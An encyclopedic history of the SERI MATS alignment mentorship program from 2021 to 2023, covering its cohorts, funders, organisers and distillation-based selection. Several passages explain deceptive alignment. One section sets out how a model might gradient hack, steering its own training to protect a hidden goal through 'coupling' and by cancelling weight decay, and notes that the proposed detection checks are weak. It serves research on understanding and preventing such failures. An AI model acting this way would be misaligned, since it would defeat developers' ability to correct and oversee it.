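# The founding and first three cohorts of SERI MATS, an AI alignment mentorship program (2021–2023)

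## What SERI MATS was and the gap it was meant to fill

SERI MATS trained people who wanted to become researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence pursue the goals its designers intend. SERI stands for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which hosted the program, and MATS stands for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. The program began in autumn 2021 as a small trial with a single mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. A full-scale program followed in Berkeley, California, in summer 2022. A third cohort started online that November and worked in Berkeley in January and February 2023. The basic format hardly changed across the three cohorts. After some weeks of part-time preparation online, an established researcher (a mentor) supervised a few newcomers (scholars) through about two months of research.

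The program still exists and is now called MATS. It had about 446 alumni by January 2026, according to the host of *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Ryan Kidd. Kidd was a scholar in the pilot, helped run the next cohort and now co-directs MATS. Much of what is known about the earliest months comes from his first-hand recollections, though he is not a disinterested source.

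### The problem the scholars worked on

A modern AI system is a neural network, a large collection of numbers that a training process adjusts until the network's outputs score well on some measure. Its developers don't write its behaviour line by line, and they can't learn why it does what it does just by reading the numbers. Alignment researchers fear that a capable enough system could pursue something its designers never wanted, with catastrophic results.

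Alignment researchers do not agree on where the difficulty lies. A research agenda is a researcher's view of what the alignment problem is and the work that follows from that view. Two agendas may have almost no methods in common, since one may call for proofs about idealised agents and another for studying the internals of trained networks. The program's organisers described the field as "pre-paradigmatic" in their announcement of the summer cohort, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), meaning that it had many promising agendas and no settled framework for choosing between them. They therefore planned to support many agendas at once, so that a fundamental mistake in one would not undermine the others.

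The program originally had a narrower focus on "alignment theory". Co-founder Oliver Zhang used the term loosely for work that reasons about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments. By the third cohort, some scholars were doing experimental work on language models, but the program kept "theory" in its name.

Interpretability researchers try to match a trained network's internal activity to concepts that a person can follow. In a paper that MATS lists among the third cohort's work, Wes Gurnee, a scholar in that cohort, and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of language models' neurons, the small computing units of a network. They used these classifiers to find single neurons that respond to a particular feature of a text.

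Inner alignment is the problem of making a trained network pursue the objective its developers trained it on. This is difficult because training rewards a network for its outputs, regardless of how it produces them. In the account Kidd credits to Hubinger, training may produce a network that contains its own optimiser, a process that searches for whatever scores best by some internal measure. That measure can differ considerably from the developers' objective and still lead to the right outputs during training.

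Deceptive alignment is a more troubling version of the same failure, in which a model behaves well in training to keep a different goal. Kidd's example is a model whose goal is to produce paperclips. If it is capable enough to recognise that it is in training, it will give its developers the outputs they want. The developers can then infer very little about its goal from good behaviour in training, since models with quite different goals would behave the same way.

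When the program began, this was an argument about future systems. Nobody could yet examine the failure in a working model, so it was a natural subject for reasoning from first principles. This probably partly explains why the program, with Hubinger as its only mentor, began with theory. In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that researchers had since built situations in which a model deceives its user to pursue an ulterior objective, but that the experimenters had deliberately given the model that objective. Kidd knew of few cases, if any, in which sustained and coherent deception had arisen from training alone.

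### The host

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) brought together Stanford faculty and students who wanted to reduce all kinds of risks that could destroy human civilisation or cause human extinction, not only those from AI. It launched on 15 May 2020 within the university's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, as an alliance of three academic programs and the local effective altruism community. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do good, and many of its members work on catastrophic risks.

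SERI grew out of a course. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) describes how Stephen Luby, a professor in the School of Medicine, wrote to Paul Edwards, a newly hired colleague he did not know, to propose that they teach a class on preventing human extinction. Edwards, who had worked on climate change for thirty years, agreed at once. By its second year the class had about 100 students and covered climate change, nuclear war, plagues and uncontrollable artificial intelligence. Luby and Edwards became SERI's leaders and, alongside the course, planned talks by outside speakers and a summer research program with $7,500 stipends for undergraduates. SERI also had reading groups, including an introductory one on AI safety listed in Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*.

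SERI's summer research program already offered a stipend, a mentor and a few months of concentrated work, as the later scholars program would. But applicants had to find the mentor and write the project proposal alone, and the 2020 proposals dealt with nuclear policy, bioengineering and, most of all, climate change. A student at a large university with many climate scientists could reasonably be expected to do this, but it was much harder in alignment, where established researchers were few and often worked outside universities. The organisers of SERI MATS therefore found the mentors first and then looked for people to work under them. SERI continued its broader program, and CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship* offered funded ten-week projects for summer 2026.

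### The missing step

The founders designed SERI MATS for people who had heard the case for worrying about advanced AI and had finished a reading group on it, such as AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across most intellectual work.) An effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, ran that course, which has since grown into the organisation BlueDot Impact. Participants learned the main arguments and the leading research agendas, but they had not done any research and had no regular route to working on the problems, whether part-time or as a job. The founders wanted to provide that route by connecting newcomers with mentors, specific subproblems and, they hoped, research organisations. In the long run, they imagined a self-sustaining community of mentors and trainees.

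Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that all five scholars in the pilot came from the first run of the Cambridge course. For both 2022 intakes, the organisers asked for an understanding of the field equivalent to having completed that course, along with technical research experience in an area such as machine learning, mathematics, physics or neuroscience. So the program took people who could already do research in another subject but knew alignment mostly from reading about it.

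In April 2022 the organisers said they believed that many people could become alignment researchers but were held back by mundane obstacles: they lacked the contacts to find a mentor, had no peers to discuss research with, could not spare the time, or were unwilling to take the risk. To address these obstacles, the program gave scholars a mentor, a cohort with shared offices and housing, and a stipend. The organisers also thought that working one-to-one with a mentor was the best and quickest way to learn alignment research, and that a reading curriculum alone was worse for many people.

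The organisers presented these claims as beliefs. They gave no count of how many people had finished a course and then left, or how many would have entered the field without help. Two of the claims are also in some tension. A large pool of capable people would be a reason to admit many of them, but the organisers wrote in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* that mentor time was their limiting constraint, and that they would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. With mentors that scarce, giving trainees money and desks does little except increase the number of people waiting for a mentor.

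The organisers' partial answer was that scholars could help their mentors in return by acting as research assistants. For the first few months, the organisers generally preferred scholars to work on the mentor's agenda rather than their own. This exchange only works if the scholar saves the mentor more time than supervision takes, which is a good reason to be highly selective. The organisers also hoped that some scholars would later become mentors themselves, but that could not happen for at least a year.

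Some people doubted that the field should grow in this way at all. Kidd recalled a circulating memo titled "against current mass movement building", which argued, among other things, that alignment was too young to absorb many newcomers, who would dilute the community and publish bad ideas that the public might then take up. Kidd had disagreements with this. The objection is weaker against a program with a few dozen carefully chosen scholars than against a recruitment drive, but it still applied to MATS because the organisers were openly trying to enlarge the field and the cohorts were growing fast.

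A more practical difficulty was finding work after training. *SERI MATS Program* (2022), which announced the winter cohort, said that scholars were expected to go on to jobs at alignment organisations, academic research, or independent work on grants. But Kidd told Into AI Safety that in the summer before that cohort, everyone came to the San Francisco Bay Area and very few got jobs, and that it was perhaps two years too soon. Kidd was describing everyone who came, not the scholars in particular, but the remark suggests that in 2022 the field had few paid positions for newly trained researchers, as well as no path out of the reading group.

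### The three cohorts

The figures the organisers announced beforehand do not always match those MATS or Kidd reported afterwards, so the table lists them separately. A dash marks a figure the organisers did not give in advance.

| Cohort | Figures | Mentors | Scholars | Online phase | Research phase | Place of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, winter 2021–22 | Planned | 1 | – | 6 weeks, autumn 2021 | 2 months | – |
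| | Reported | 1 | 5 | 6 weeks | 2 months | Shared office and housing |
| Summer 2022 | Planned | 6 | – | 4 weeks of training (6 June–1 July), then a 2-week research sprint (4–15 July) | 8 weeks (25 July–16 September) | Berkeley |
| | Reported | 7 | 31 | 5 weeks | 8 weeks | Berkeley |
| Winter 2022–23 | Planned | 17 | – | 6 weeks (from 7 November) | 8 weeks (3 January–24 February) | Berkeley |
| | Reported | 17 | 58 | 6 weeks | 2 months | Berkeley |

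According to the reported figures, the number of scholars grew almost twelvefold in little more than a year. The number of mentors grew faster, so the average number of scholars per mentor fell from five in the pilot to between four and five in summer 2022, and to between three and four the following winter.

The pilot's count of five scholars is the least certain entry because it comes from Kidd alone, but it roughly fits the published total. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* gives 155 scholars since late 2021. The fourth cohort, in summer 2023, had 60, and adding 5, 31 and 58 gives 154. The online trial was probably larger than five, since the organisers expected ten to fifteen write-ups from it, one per participant. Five is therefore most likely the number who went on to the research phase. Kidd came to Berkeley during the pilot and met the organisers there, but the other scholars may have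 worked elsewhere.

For summer 2022, the organisers named six mentors in April and planned six weeks online, including the sprint, a short trial project to test the fit between scholar and mentor. MATS now reports seven mentors and five weeks. The seventh mentor may have been William Saunders, then at OpenAI, whom the organisers had not named in April. *Dane Sherburn*, MATS's profile of a former scholar, lists Saunders as Sherburn's mentor in an "Autumn 2022" cohort. The program's own sequence has no autumn 2022 cohort, but the summer cohort ran into September, so the profile may be referring to that one. The online period may have been a week shorter because it started late, though this is a guess. The organisers had extended the application deadline from 15 to 22 May and sent at least some acceptances after the promised date of 27 May.

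The winter figures agree better, but the mentors' names do not fully match. *SERI MATS Program* names seventeen mentors but not Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher whom MATS later counted among that winter's mentors. If seventeen is the right total, at least one person on the announced list did not take part. The organisers planned to bring only "select scholars" from the online training to Berkeley, and it is unclear whether the figure of 58 scholars includes everyone who began the training or only those who made the trip.

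## Finding a host, organisers and money

SERI gave the program its name and first organisers, but no money. In *SERI MATS Program*, the organisers told applicants for the winter cohort that "SERI itself cannot provide any funding", but offered them stipends of up to $22,000 each. Outside grantmakers supplied the money, and most of it went to a separate organisation, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI).

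### A charity for university groups

BERI is an independent charity that works with university research groups on existential risk. BERI (2024) says it takes on tasks that such groups would find difficult or impossible to get done through their university's administration. It was the fiscal sponsor of SERI MATS, which had no legal existence of its own, so BERI received and held the project's donations and paid its costs. BERI also employed staff, including Ryan Kidd, who was on its payroll in 2023 as full-time co-director of the MATS program, according to Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a summary of BERI's tax filings.

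SERI had used this route before. In March 2021 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a $210,000 grant to BERI for the stipends of SERI's summer research fellows (Longterm Wiki, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, gave $333,000 that year for BERI's work with SERI (Longterm Wiki, *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration*). So when SERI MATS began that autumn, its founders did not need to set up a charity or find a new way to pay people.

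In January 2022, just after the pilot's online trial, BERI surveyed its university partners to estimate how much its help mattered. It wrote to 58 people and 28 replied. They estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have gone ahead more slowly or taken more of their own time. These are guesses by people who had mostly received help recently, and BERI did not ask about MATS in particular. Still, a two-month program needs its money quickly, so a long delay could have been as bad as a refusal.

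Until 2023, BERI had only one full-time core staff member, who served more than a dozen university groups. By then, the MATS grants alone came to millions of dollars.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy, which is now Coefficient Giving, was by far the largest funder. It awarded about $5.5 million for the first three cohorts.

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | BERI | $195,000 | Pilot |
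| April 2022 | BERI | $1,008,127 | Summer 2022 cohort |
| October 2022 | Conjecture | $457,380 | London extension, summer 2022 cohort |
| November 2022 | BERI | $2,047,268 | Winter 2022–23 cohort |
| November 2022 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Winter 2022–23 cohort |
| April 2023 | Conjecture | $245,000 | London extension, winter 2022–23 cohort |

Several rows combine multiple awards. Open Philanthropy supported the pilot through three grants and the summer program through three more. It changed the summer figure in January 2023, about four months after the scholars had finished in Berkeley, so the organisers may not have expected the full $1,008,127 when they planned the summer.

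Conjecture, an alignment company in London, provided office space and operations support for scholars who continued their research there. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* dates its first grant to October 2022 but identifies the cohort only as one that had started in Berkeley. This must be the summer cohort, because its research phase had ended on 16 September and the winter scholars had not yet begun their online training. The second grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*, was explicitly for the third cohort.

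For that third cohort, Open Philanthropy gave the larger part of its main support to BERI and the smaller part to AI Safety Support, a charity that helped people enter the field. It described the two grants in almost identical words, without explaining the split in either description. The award date of the second grant comes from *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*, published by Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations.

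AI Safety Support may have paid the stipends. If all 58 winter scholars earned the full $22,000, the stipends would have totalled $1,276,000, which is less than its grant. The organisers had told applicants in October that the money would come from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism fund that mostly makes small grants to individuals and new projects. But the fund's published grants for the following months include nothing on that scale for the winter program, so the plan may have changed.

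The fund did support the summer program, with a grant of $316,000 in June 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). (This Zhang is Linchuan Zhang, a manager of the fund, not the program's co-founder Oliver Zhang.) Caleb Parikh, who wrote up the decision, agreed with the founders that newcomers had lacked a regular route into research, and added that many openings were informal and found by writing to strangers or meeting researchers at conferences. Parikh was puzzled that research organisations did not run larger internships themselves, and guessed that MATS looked after its scholars better than an organisation running its first small internship would, though an internship leads more naturally to a job with a manager. Parikh listed seven mentors for that summer, the six the organisers had announced in April and Mark Xu, so Xu is a better candidate than William Saunders for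 the unnamed seventh mentor.

The fund's assessment of MATS was not fully independent of Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022 and employed Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund and first evaluated the MATS grant.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, had a shared office in Berkeley where Kidd spent time in early 2022. In October, the organisers thanked Lightcone and Conjecture for their support but did not say what Lightcone had contributed. It seems most likely to have been office space, the value of which would not appear in any of the grants.

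Kidd told Haimes, the host of Into AI Safety, that the program took no money from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Kidd remembered the summer of 2022 as a time when everyone was getting funded and FTX money was everywhere. FTX collapsed in November, just as the third cohort began its training. The collapse still affected the scholars' prospects, because the Future Fund was one of two places the organisers had said they could apply for grants after the program. The other was the Long-Term Future Fund, which raised its standards at the end of 2022 because the whole field had less money. Bergal and colleagues estimated that under the new standard it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

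### What a summer scholar cost

The organisers promised each summer scholar $6,000 for completing the training and research sprint, and $16,000 at the end of the research phase. For 31 scholars that comes to:

31 × ($6,000 + $16,000) = $682,000

Open Philanthropy's grant to BERI for the same cohort was $1,008,127, or about $32,500 for each of the 31 scholars. If the stipends came out of it, about $10,500 a scholar remained for everything else. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* had promised to cover all expenses, including accommodation, offices and events, and the organisers also had staff to pay. That budget would have been tight but possible for eight weeks in Berkeley.

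But it isn't clear who paid the stipends. When the organisers announced them in April, they didn't say who was funding them. Open Philanthropy described its grant as support for the program in general, and the Long-Term Future Fund described its own in much the same way. The fund's $316,000 would have covered less than half of the $682,000 in stipends. Most likely, the two funders' money together paid for stipends and running costs. In that case the budget was $1,324,127, or about $42,700 a scholar, with about $20,700 of that left after stipends.

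This figure leaves out mentors' time, which the organisers considered their scarcest resource, and any free office space. Including the London extension would add $457,380, though only some of the scholars went. The Long-Term Future Fund also supported some people individually. In July 2022 it gave Viktoria Malyasova $4,400 to study before the program started. In September and October it made at least four grants, worth $238,000 in total, to scholars who wanted to continue alignment research after the summer. The largest was $100,000 to David Udell for a year's work. The cost of producing a working researcher includes these grants too, because eight weeks was rarely enough.

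The winter cohort looks more expensive. The two November grants come to $3,585,268, or about $61,800 for each of 58 scholars, roughly 45% more than the combined summer figure. Part of the increase may have paid for permanent staff or extensions. The pilot's $195,000 comes to $39,000 for each of its five scholars, but this overstates the cost per head because the organisers also paid the other participants in the online trial.

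### The organisers

Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop founded the program. Both had already worked on hackathons and summer research programs for SERI, according to the ARM Fund, which lists the second cohort among the projects it has supported. They seem to have started with little pay. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Zhang $3,600 in February 2022 for running the mentorship program with Hubinger. In June it gave Warlop $27,000, recorded as a retroactive grant, for managing the first two rounds, so Warlop probably did much of the work before knowing whether anyone would pay for it.

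The following account comes mainly from Kidd's memory, as told to Haimes several years later. When Kidd met the organisers in Berkeley during the pilot, he gave them many recommendations for running the program, and they invited him to help with the next round. Zhang left to found the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, with Dan Hendrycks. Warlop stayed to help run one more program, and Christian Smith joined shortly afterwards as Kidd's co-director.

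This is one participant's account, and it makes the handover sound slightly quicker than it was. Kidd, Warlop and Smith all signed *SERI MATS Program* on 8 October 2022, so Warlop was still involved when the program was recruiting its third cohort. Neither Zhang nor Warlop has given a comparable account of why they moved on.

According to his forum profile, Kidd was still finishing a doctorate in physics at the University of Queensland, where he had also organised the effective altruism group from 2018 to 2021. He told Haimes that he first managed people professionally at MATS. Smith had studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford, done research at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and worked in operations at several organisations. MATS now describes both as co-founders, which is fair for the later independent organisation, but they did not start the 2021 program.

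The change in leadership could easily have ended the program. Within about a year both founders had left or were leaving, and an inexperienced manager had taken over while the cohorts were growing fast. The host, BERI, probably helped. It kept the accounts and already had a relationship with the main funder, so the founders' departure did not interrupt funding. Unlike an outside hire, Kidd also knew from the pilot what it was like to be a scholar. He said MATS outlived many projects from 2022 because he and Smith insisted on ordinary institutions, such as a human resources department and a policy for dealing with problems among participants, and because he worked hard to understand how Open Philanthropy made its decisions.

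### Leaving SERI and BERI

Using an existing organisation as host was the right choice for the pilot. Nobody knew whether the format would work, and if it failed, the founders could stop without having to wind up a charity. By the third cohort, the case for this arrangement was weaker. The scholars worked in Berkeley or London under mentors from many organisations, and the staff needed continuity between cohorts. Stanford's role was small, but its initiative still came first in the program's name. The program's money came through three recipients, each with its own accounts and rules.

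The program separated from SERI in the second half of 2023 or soon after. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy funded the fourth cohort with $428,942 to BERI and $1,240,840 to AI Safety Support, and both grants were still for a collaboration with SERI. Open Philanthropy's next award, of $2,641,368, was for a collaboration between BERI and AI Safety Support, with no mention of SERI. The organisers had already dropped "SERI" from the title of their call for applicants for winter 2023–24. They do not appear to have published a reason.

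According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, BERI was the fiscal sponsor until the start of 2024, when MATS Research became an independent public charity. BERI sent it $1,000 on 29 January 2024, apparently as a test payment, and $499,000 four days later. Further transfers brought the total to $1.95 million by March 2025. From June 2024 Open Philanthropy could pay the charity directly, and it awarded $3,382,029 for the next two programs, according to its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*.

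The program has kept the initials MATS but changed its full name twice. "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" became "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", which suited a program that had come to include interpretability and governance. *Apply to MATS 8.0* (2025) still used that name. MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, according to the Alignment Forum's *SERI MATS* entry.

Independence gave MATS its own board, bank account and employees, but not a wider range of donors. In 2025 the charity received about $20.9 million in cash, about 96% of it from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. A funder can influence research without owning the organisation that supports it. Haimes raised this concern with Kidd, suggesting that MATS chose its mentors according to what would attract funding. Kidd rejected the charge, but agreed that in the early days MATS had more discussions with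 Open Philanthropy's grant managers about which kinds of research they wanted to support. He had also based the committee that advises on mentors on the experts whom Open Philanthropy itself would consult. By his account, the funder later came to trust the program's choices and left them to MATS. This gave MATS real freedom in day-to-day decisions, though it earned that freedom partly by learning to make the choices its funder would have made.

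## The 2021 pilot: choosing scholars by a paid trial

In autumn 2021 the organisers of the pilot asked discussion leaders on the AGI Safety Fundamentals course which participants had seemed promising, and then interviewed those the leaders named. Nobody could apply. Six weeks of paid trial work, at ten hours a week, followed the interviews. Evan Hubinger then decided who would go on to two months of research.

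Zhang, Hubinger and Warlop (2021) described this procedure in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* on 5 December, just after the six-week trial had ended, so it must have begun in late October. The participants worked through Hubinger's reading list, and then each wrote a distillation, a clear rewriting and extension of an existing piece of research. Each participant signed up for a piece that interested them from those Hubinger had picked. Most were posts from the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work.

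*Evidence Sets* (2021), one of the posts that came out of the trial, proposed searching the machine learning literature for evidence about which solutions neural networks tend to settle on. It reported about 60 to 80 hours of work on the subject. Ryan Kidd described the trial to Haimes as a fairly informal online reading group. He recalled reading many texts by Hubinger and by Paul Christiano, another leading alignment theorist, and said they had a massive influence.

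In the research phase, scholars would choose a problem from Hubinger's list of subproblems and work on it alone or in teams. If Hubinger thought the research was good, the organisers hoped to support them for longer. Hubinger set the reading, chose the pieces, supervised the writing, judged the results and supplied the research problems. This was hardly avoidable with one mentor, and a mentor who will spend two months supervising someone should have a large say in who it is. But a candidate whose strengths Hubinger did not see had nobody else to turn to. The organisers partly allowed for this by inviting researchers Hubinger knew to offer to mentor any participant whose post they liked, but the pilot doesn't seem to have gained a second mentor this way.

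### How many people got through

The organisers planned to publish a couple of posts each day from 7 to 17 December, and ten to fifteen were expected in all. At least nine, and perhaps slightly more, appeared, at a slower pace than planned. The first was Cameron Berg's, on 7 December. The last of the nine, *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), came out on 18 December, a day after the announced end.

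If five people reached the research phase, Hubinger admitted between a third (five of fifteen) and 56% (five of nine) of the participants. That is a generous pass rate for a program whose organisers later worried so much about mentors' time, but much of the selection had happened before the trial. The organisers did not say how many people the discussion leaders had named, how many were turned down after an interview, or what the trial paid.

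A first-hand account confirms the admission of only one of the five scholars, Kidd, who soon became an organiser. Vivek Hebbar, who later worked on loss basins, was probably also one of the five. LessWrong files a February 2022 post by Hebbar under the program's name, and the research phase would have been ending about then.

### Peter Barnett on gradient hacking

Peter Barnett's distillation, *Understanding Gradient Hacking*, discussed one of Hubinger's ideas, a possible failure in which a model steers its own training. Hubinger had introduced the term "gradient hacking" for it in 2019.

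Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's numbers, called parameters, to reduce a measure of its error, called the loss. At each step, the training algorithm calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. Since the loss depends on the model's outputs, a model that understood its training well enough could in principle choose outputs that lead to the changes it wants. A deceptively aligned model would have a reason to do this, because training might otherwise overwrite its hidden goal.

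Barnett took the name from Hubinger, along with the picture of a trained network that contains its own optimiser and the concern with deception. The post also used an objection by Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher. Ngo argued that when a model first begins to gradient hack, its parameters are still very close to those of a model that doesn't, so if gradient hacking makes it perform worse, gradient descent will push the parameters back.

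Barnett's main addition was "coupling", a condition under which training would not remove the ability to gradient hack. If that ability comes from the same general competence that makes the model good at its task, any small change that weakened it would also worsen task performance and raise the loss, so gradient descent would not make the change. If a separate part of the network does the gradient hacking, training can gradually remove that part and leave the useful parts intact.

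Barnett gave a small example of how one could try to get around this by tying the separate part to the rest of the network. Wherever the useful computation needs the number 2, the network instead adds up the parameters of the gradient-hacking part and divides by a fixed number *n*, equal to half their original sum. If the parameters originally add up to 10, *n* is 5 and the result is 2. If training changes their sum to 8, the result is 1.6 and the useful computation goes wrong. This would protect the gradient-hacking part for a while, but Barnett expected it to fail eventually, because training tends to favour simpler networks and would replace the expression with 2.

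The post included a little mathematics too. Many developers use weight decay, a technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If α is the size of the training steps, Λ the strength of the decay and L the loss, then each parameter Θᵢ changes by

ΔΘᵢ = −α(∂L/∂Θᵢ + ΛΘᵢ)

A model could cancel the decay if its loss contained the term −(Λ/2)ΣΘᵢ². The derivative of that term with respect to Θᵢ is −ΛΘᵢ, which exactly offsets the +ΛΘᵢ in the formula. Barnett thought this would be difficult for a real model to achieve, though it might approximate it.

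Barnett suggested making gradient hacking harder with larger training steps, stronger weight decay, and a check for parameters whose gradients are exactly zero suspiciously often. In the post, Barnett called all three methods weak. A model that can already gradient hack may also be able to hide from its developers, so Barnett preferred methods that stop training from producing such a model, such as rewarding transparency from the start.

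One commenter found a gap in Barnett's argument that a gradient hacker which deliberately fails in order to protect itself will generally do worse on the training objective. The commenter replied that this holds only for a "nonconvergent" gradient hacker, which keeps its parameters at a point where the loss could still fall, and not for a "convergent" one, whose parameters are already at a minimum of the loss. Barnett's coupling condition, if it held throughout training, would imply the convergent kind, because every small change that hurt the model's own objective would also hurt the training objective. So the kind of gradient hacker that Barnett found most plausible need not do worse on the training objective. The commenter admitted that the argument was rough, and added that Hubinger, too, used "gradient hacking" to mean the convergent kind.

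Another comment was a shorter question, and a more awkward one for a theory program, about whether the examples worked in a toy neural network or whether gradient descent would find a way around the apparent minimum. Barnett had said in the post that toy models were hard to design because coupling requires a model with some general competence. That is a fair reason for not testing the main claim, but it is less convincing for the example with the number 2, which looks small enough to build and would have shown how long the protection lasted.

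### Three other distillations

Cameron Berg started from the work of Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to building safe AI. Berg's central claim in *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (2021) is that fully understanding the brain's algorithms would show how to build a general intelligence at least as aligned with human values as a typical human brain. Berg proposed focusing on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, and affective empathy, the ability to share their feelings.

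Hubinger criticised the post in public while deciding whether to admit its author. Hubinger argued that an AI that predicted people well would have to acquire theory of mind anyway, so copying the human version would add little. He thought empathy was a better target because prediction doesn't require it. Berg agreed about empathy but replied that researchers might have to understand theory of mind before they could understand empathy. Hubinger also questioned Berg's emphasis on online learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use. Byrnes sided with Berg on this point, arguing that people learn and act at the same time, and that a brain that couldn't do so would resemble that of someone with severe amnesia.

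Charlie Steiner, another commenter, raised the more basic objection that humans are not reliably safe for other humans, and that their limitations may be part of what makes some of them trustworthy. A brain-like AI might therefore be safe at human level but unsafe with ten times the resources. Berg replied that the claim was only about matching a typical human brain, which is narrower and less reassuring. Berg continued to work on the subject, and Berg's profile lists a later post on alignment through "prosocial brain algorithms" and a job researching prosocial alignment at the company AE Studio.

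L Rudolf L worked from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), a paper by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike. Distributional shift is a change in the data a system receives, and it is auto-induced when the system's own outputs cause it. For example, a program that recommends news might change its readers' tastes and so make them easier to predict. The paper provides simple tests for whether a training method gives a system an incentive to do this. It also distinguishes a system with no incentive to change people's preferences, which may still change them by accident, from one with an incentive to keep preferences fixed. The second could be worse, since people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

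Callum McDougall wrote about the natural abstraction hypothesis, an idea from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It holds that the world is structured so that very different minds will learn many of the same high-level concepts, such as "tree". If so, an AI's internal concepts may correspond to human ones closely enough for people to find and use them. McDougall set out the hypothesis's implications and the evidence for it. This was a good task for a newcomer, because someone can assess the evidence for an idea without having to prove it.

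### Distillation as a test

The task suited Hubinger's purpose because a distillation is a finished piece of work, and a judge who knows the original can see at once whether the writer has understood it, whereas an interview shows how well someone talks about research. The best distillations turn a vague claim into an example small enough for a reader to find the mistake, as Barnett's did with the number 2. Mark Xu, later a mentor in the summer 2022 cohort, had already written distillations of Hubinger's and Christiano's ideas, apparently as a way into technical research.

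The trial did not test whether participants could find a good research question themselves, one of the hardest parts of research, because they chose from questions Hubinger had selected. It was also too short to show how someone copes when a month's work leads nowhere, and participants did not have to prove a theorem or run an experiment. These gaps mattered less in the pilot than they would have later, since the scholars would again choose from a list Hubinger had written.

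The posts were not entirely the participants' own work. Most say they were written under Hubinger's "direct guidance and mentorship". Barnett thanked four other people for their feedback, including Oliver Zhang, and the strategy-stealing post thanks McDougall. An outside reader could not tell who had contributed what, but Hubinger could, at least in part. He had also seen how each participant responded to advice, which probably matters more to a mentor than the final text.

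The test left room for disagreement with the original. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* examined Christiano's assumption that people with aligned AI can copy any good strategy available to an unaligned AI, and so keep roughly their share of influence over the future. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof technique in game theory, and the post showed that the technique almost never applies directly to the cases alignment researchers discuss. Its author thought it practically impossible to make the assumption true. A commenter agreed that the assumption was false but noted that Christiano's post had already given most of the reasons.

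Public comments helped show where an explanation had failed. One reader of *Universality and the "Filter"* (2021), which proposed a way of analysing the risks in a powerful AI's outputs, was "very confused" about what it offered beyond telling human overseers to be careful. Hubinger already knew the ideas, so he might not have noticed that the explanation would confuse someone new to them.

The organisers learned much less from votes. *MATS Program*, LessWrong's list of posts connected with the program, gives vote and comment counts for five of the December distillations, but these include votes and comments that arrived after Hubinger had made the decisions.

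| Author | Subject | Date (December 2021) | Reading time | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron Berg | Neuroscience | 7 | 23 min | 66 | 18 |
| Ryan Kidd | Inaccessible information | 9 | 8 min | 27 | 6 |
| L Rudolf L | Auto-induced distributional shift | 13 | 16 min | 33 | 4 |
| Callum McDougall | Natural abstractions | 14 | 19 min | 44 | 9 |
| Oliver Sourbut | Motivations and natural selection | 16 | 42 min | 16 | 0 |

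Kidd's post, *Introduction to inaccessible information*, explained Christiano's concern that a model may contain information its developers need but cannot easily extract. The post has fewer points than three of the other four, but Hubinger admitted Kidd. Sourbut's post, the longest of the five, has no comments. Sourbut's post five months later, on when gradient descent is mathematically equivalent to natural selection, has 73 points and 19 comments. An organiser who had gone by the public response would have ranked Sourbut last. Readers vote for posts that interest them and that they have time to finish, and neither is a good measure of the author's research ability.

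The organisers promised a concluding post with their takeaways a week or two after the last distillation, and offered to tell the story of the program's creation if people were interested. Neither seems to have appeared. LessWrong's list includes retrospectives on the summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 cohorts but none on the pilot. The list also omits Barnett's post and even the pilot's announcement, so this is not conclusive. A post on the pilot would have been most useful within a few months, when the organisers were planning a much larger program. Without one, nobody outside the program can judge whether distillation picked the right scholars, because they can't compare the people Hubinger admitted with those turned down.

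### Nomination or an open call

Asking discussion leaders for names took the organisers almost no effort. The leaders had discussed alignment with the participants for weeks and had seen who did the reading, who asked good questions and who changed their mind for good reasons, little of which shows on an application form.

Nomination also made the trial affordable, since 15 participants at 60 hours each came to 900 paid hours. If an open call had brought in 200 people and all of them had done the trial, it would have taken 12,000 paid hours, and one mentor could not have supervised 200 distillations. The organisers would have needed another test to narrow the field first, and in the autumn of 2021 they had neither the staff to run one nor any experience of what to look for.

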